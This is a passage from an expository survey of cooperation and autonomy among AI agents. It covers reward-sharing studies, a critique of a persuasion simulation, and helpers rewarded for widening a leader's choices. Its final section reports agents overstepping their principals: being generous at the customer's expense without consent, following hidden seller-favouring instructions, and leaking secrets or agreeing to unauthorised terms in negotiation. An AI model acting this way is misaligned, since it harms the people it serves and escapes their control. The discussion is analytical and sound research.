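Each agent now gains 0.2 by cooperating, whatever the other does. At s = 2/3, an agent gives its partner's original payoff half the weight of its own, the same proportion as with λ = 1. But under reward exchange the defector also takes on part of a lone cooperator's loss, so the cooperator gets −1.8 instead of −3. With a prosocial weight, the cooperator would still get −3, because the weight changes only how an agent ranks the outcomes.

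Willis and colleagues assume that agents value a common currency and can make binding agreements. Even then, some agents may refuse to exchange rewards. In the game of Chicken, a player does best by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. With the payoffs Willis and colleagues use, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 4. A player confident that its opponent will cooperate has no reason to give up any of its reward, although the exchange would make cooperation each player's best choice.

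### Larger groups and learning agents

The share an agent can keep usually falls as a group grows. Let d be what an agent gives up by cooperating and c the total benefit to the others. In the many-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, the self-interest level is

s* = c/(c + d(n − 1))

With c = 2 and d = 1, the share each agent can keep is 2/3 for two agents, 1/3 for five and about 2 per cent for a hundred. In a large group, what an agent gives away is split among so many others that it has to give away almost everything to give each of them a large enough stake in its results.

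Directing transfers to particular agents can avoid this. Suppose the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next. If every agent transfers reward only to the one whose cooperation benefits it, each can keep two thirds of its own reward, however large the ring is. A computer can search for the best set of transfers in less regular games, but in one test the search time roughly tripled with each additional agent.

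*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the level for games that unfold over time. The researchers first trained agents on their own rewards, so that they learned selfish habits, then made them share more and more until the group came close to its best performance. With seven agents, each could keep between 29 and 33 per cent of its own reward in Commons Harvest, where agents must avoid stripping the apple patches, and between 25 and 29 per cent in Clean Up. If seven agents shared everything equally, each would keep 14 per cent.

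These are cautious estimates. Agents that had only played alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, also learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their own reward, though they took longer. Sharing did not help in a third game, about gathering mushrooms. The game was not a social dilemma, because mushrooms that benefited everyone also rewarded the agent that picked them. A group that shares rewards without first checking whether it faces a social dilemma may give up self-interest without any benefit.

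### Why keeping reward is not keeping autonomy

In one run of Clean Up, three agents cleaned the river at first but left as soon as apples appeared. After the agents learned to share rewards, one of the three became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the other agents earned.

At a self-interest level of 25 per cent, an agent keeps 0.25 of each apple it picks and receives 0.125 of each apple that another agent picks. Cleaning is therefore worthwhile if the others gain more than two apples for every apple the cleaner gives up. The cleaner can still walk to the field at any time, so it has kept all its actions. But one cannot tell from the 25 per cent figure whether the cleaner agreed to the exchange, can end it, or had any real alternative to cleaning.

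An agent can also keep all its reward and have very little freedom. If a regimented system blocks every action except cleaning, the agent still has a self-interest level of 100 per cent. In the many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the level falls from 2/3 to 1/3 when the group grows from two agents to five, although each agent still has the same two actions. Self-interest measures how an agent's objective weighs its own results against others', while autonomy is about which decisions it can make.

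The measure is still useful to a designer who wants to interfere as little as possible with agents' incentives. A group can calculate how much sharing a game requires and share no more than that. The measure is not enough to determine whether that amount is acceptable or who should decide.

### A simulation that gives autonomy a score

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, tried to score autonomy directly. They simulated 80 agents in a network where a few agents had many more connections than the rest. At regular intervals, a language model proposed a way to persuade the agents to cooperate, and the researchers added other candidate messages, many of them manipulative by design. The simulated agents did not read the messages. Each followed a formula that determined how likely it was to cooperate.

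The researchers compared three ways to choose a message:

- unrestricted persuasion picked whatever promised the most cooperation, which was an appeal to fear every time;
- a simple filter removed appeals to fear, false or exaggerated claims and very intense messages, then picked the most intense one left;
- full governance used the same filter but preferred gentler messages, and also weakened their effect and made it fade faster.

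They multiplied cooperation and autonomy by scores for honesty and for fairness between well-connected and other agents. The table gives the results, along with the product of cooperation and autonomy alone.

| | Cooperation | Autonomy | Cooperation × autonomy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted persuasion** | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.757 | 0.645 |
| **Simple filter** | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.770 | 0.733 |
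| **Full governance** | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.758 | 0.741 |

Full governance had the best combined score, but its lead came from its honesty and fairness scores. On cooperation and autonomy alone, the simple filter did best, and full governance did no better than unrestricted persuasion.

The results seem to show that cooperation costs autonomy. However, the trade-off follows directly from two of the simulation's equations. An agent cooperates with probability

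P = σ(−0.25 + 2.1p + 0.85es)

where p is its disposition to cooperate, e is how much persuasion it has been exposed to, and s is now how susceptible it is. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The group's autonomy is

A = 1 − 0.18 × (the average of es)

The same product, es, raises cooperation in the first equation and lowers autonomy in the second. For an agent with the average starting disposition of 0.42, raising es from 0 to 1 increases the probability of cooperation from 0.65 to 0.81. If the group's average es rises by 1, autonomy falls from 1 to 0.82.

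The loss of autonomy from persuasion is therefore an assumption of the simulation, not a result. de Curtò and de Zarzà report that each extra percentage point of cooperation under unrestricted persuasion comes with a loss of more than one point of autonomy. That rate depends on their choice of 0.18. If they had chosen 0.09, autonomy under unrestricted persuasion would have been about 0.93 instead of 0.867, with no change in the agents' behavior. The three methods ranked in the same order in all five repetitions, which is expected because the equations largely determine the order.

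The score also treats all influence alike, so an honest argument and a frightening lie reduce autonomy equally if they produce the same exposure. Castelfranchi's van, by contrast, keeps its autonomy when it changes a decision because of a credible message. The score also doesn't count lasting changes to an agent's disposition, which are arguably a greater threat to its motivational autonomy than brief pressure. Such changes apparently occurred during the run under full governance. Agents cooperated 77 per cent of the time, but with so little exposure, agents with the starting disposition would have cooperated only about 67 per cent of the time.

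An experiment could show a trade-off only if it measured autonomy separately from persuasion. For example, researchers could give some agents a good reason not to cooperate and count how many still refused to cooperate for that reason after hearing the messages.

### Helping others by widening their choices

Some forms of cooperation may increase another agent's autonomy. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to give another agent, the leader, as many options as possible. They reason that having more options usually makes it easier for an agent to get whatever it wants, so the helper does not need to know the leader's goal. This avoids a common difficulty for prosocial agents.

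The simplest measure of choice is the number of different states the leader could reach within n steps. The helper learns a policy that maximises

Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ)

where C(sₜ) is the leader's choice in the state at step t and γ is the discount factor. Counting states is impractical in large environments, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also used entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. Their cheapest version takes the entropy of the leader's next action. If the leader is equally likely to make any of four moves, the entropy is 2 bits. If it is certain to make one particular move, the entropy is 0.

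In one test, the leader's goal was an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch, because an open door let the leader reach more places. In another game, two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. Helpers rewarded for giving the leader more choice helped it collect about as many apples as helpers rewarded directly for the apples.

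Three helpers also learned to shield a leader from agents chasing it, and they protected it better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's reward changed mainly when it was caught, while its range of choices changed constantly, which gave the helpers more to learn from. In both this game and the apple game, however, the researchers calculated the leader's range of choices directly from its policy. A helper that met a stranger would have to estimate that range by watching the stranger act.

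Widening choices can also go wrong. In a further test, the leader's apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some helpers that looked only a step or so ahead kept the leader from the apple by blocking the entrance, because the leader had fewer moves available inside. Looking further ahead solved the problem in this test, but the entropy measure has a similar weakness. A leader that knows where it is going has a predictable next move, so by this measure it appears to have little choice even when nothing restricts it.

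This kind of help supports the leader's executive autonomy without interfering with its goals, although the helper's own motive still comes from its designer. The effect on autonomy also depends on whose choices are counted, because the helpers that protected the leader left its pursuers with fewer options. None of the leaders could gain by exploiting its helper. In a social dilemma a partner could, and an agent that wanted only to widen that partner's choices would have no reason to stop it from defecting.

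### When generosity is at the principal's expense

An agent usually acts for a principal, who may lose out if the agent is free to be generous. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* gives the example of someone who lets an agent use their bank account but would not want it to give indiscriminately to charity, however good its intentions. Unless the principal says otherwise, Wyse and colleagues want the agent to pursue its given goals "selfishly" and to cooperate only when both sides benefit.

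A prosocial weight can lead an agent to exceed that limit. Suppose a supplier asks a customer's agent to accept a late delivery that would cost the customer 100 euros and save the supplier 250. An agent with λ = 1 will accept without asking for anything, because it accepts any loss to the customer if the other side gains more than twice as much. Total welfare rises by 150 euros, but the customer is 100 euros worse off and never agreed to that. With a contract, the supplier could pay the customer 175 euros for the delay, and each side would gain 75.

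Huang and colleagues show that prosocial agents can make everyone better off, but only if each agent's payoff exceeds what it would get in the best selfish equilibrium. Two principals in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet that condition if both their agents are prosocial, since each principal then gets −1 instead of −2. The customer in the delivery example meets it only if it can expect similar favours in return.

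*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) states that human agents have a legal duty of loyalty, which requires that all the benefits of their actions go to their principal. An agent that deprives the principal of a benefit by putting its own values first breaches this duty. The paper recommends training AI agents to be loyal except where an action would break the law. It also describes a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour certain sellers, even when others are cheaper. A developer that secretly makes an agent prosocial has better intentions, but in both cases someone other than the user has decided whom the agent serves.

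However, strict loyalty brings back the original problem. Defecting is often legal, so two perfectly loyal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma will both defect unless they can make a contract or their principals let them be more generous.

Contracts can also override the principal, the person an agent acts for. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that a person who asks an agent to settle a medical bill or sell a bicycle gives it private information and the authority to bind them. Tests of negotiating agents usually measure how many deals they close and how much value those deals create, but an agent could close every deal and still reveal its principal's secrets or agree to terms the principal never authorised. The benchmark therefore includes a simulated principal that can give consent and whose instructions may change during the negotiation.

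Ordinary tests of helpfulness can reward disloyalty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) notes that they count helping the person in the conversation as success, including when the agent is bargaining against that person. A model that does well on such tests could give away too much even if no designer chose to make it prosocial.

The principal can keep control by limiting how generous the agent may be. A firm might let its agent accept delays that cost up to 50 euros to maintain good relations, and require approval for anything larger. If the payment system enforces that limit, the agent cannot exceed it even when it has a good reason. This kind of enforcement, called regimentation, reduces the agent's autonomy, but the firm may be unwilling to let the agent negotiate without it.
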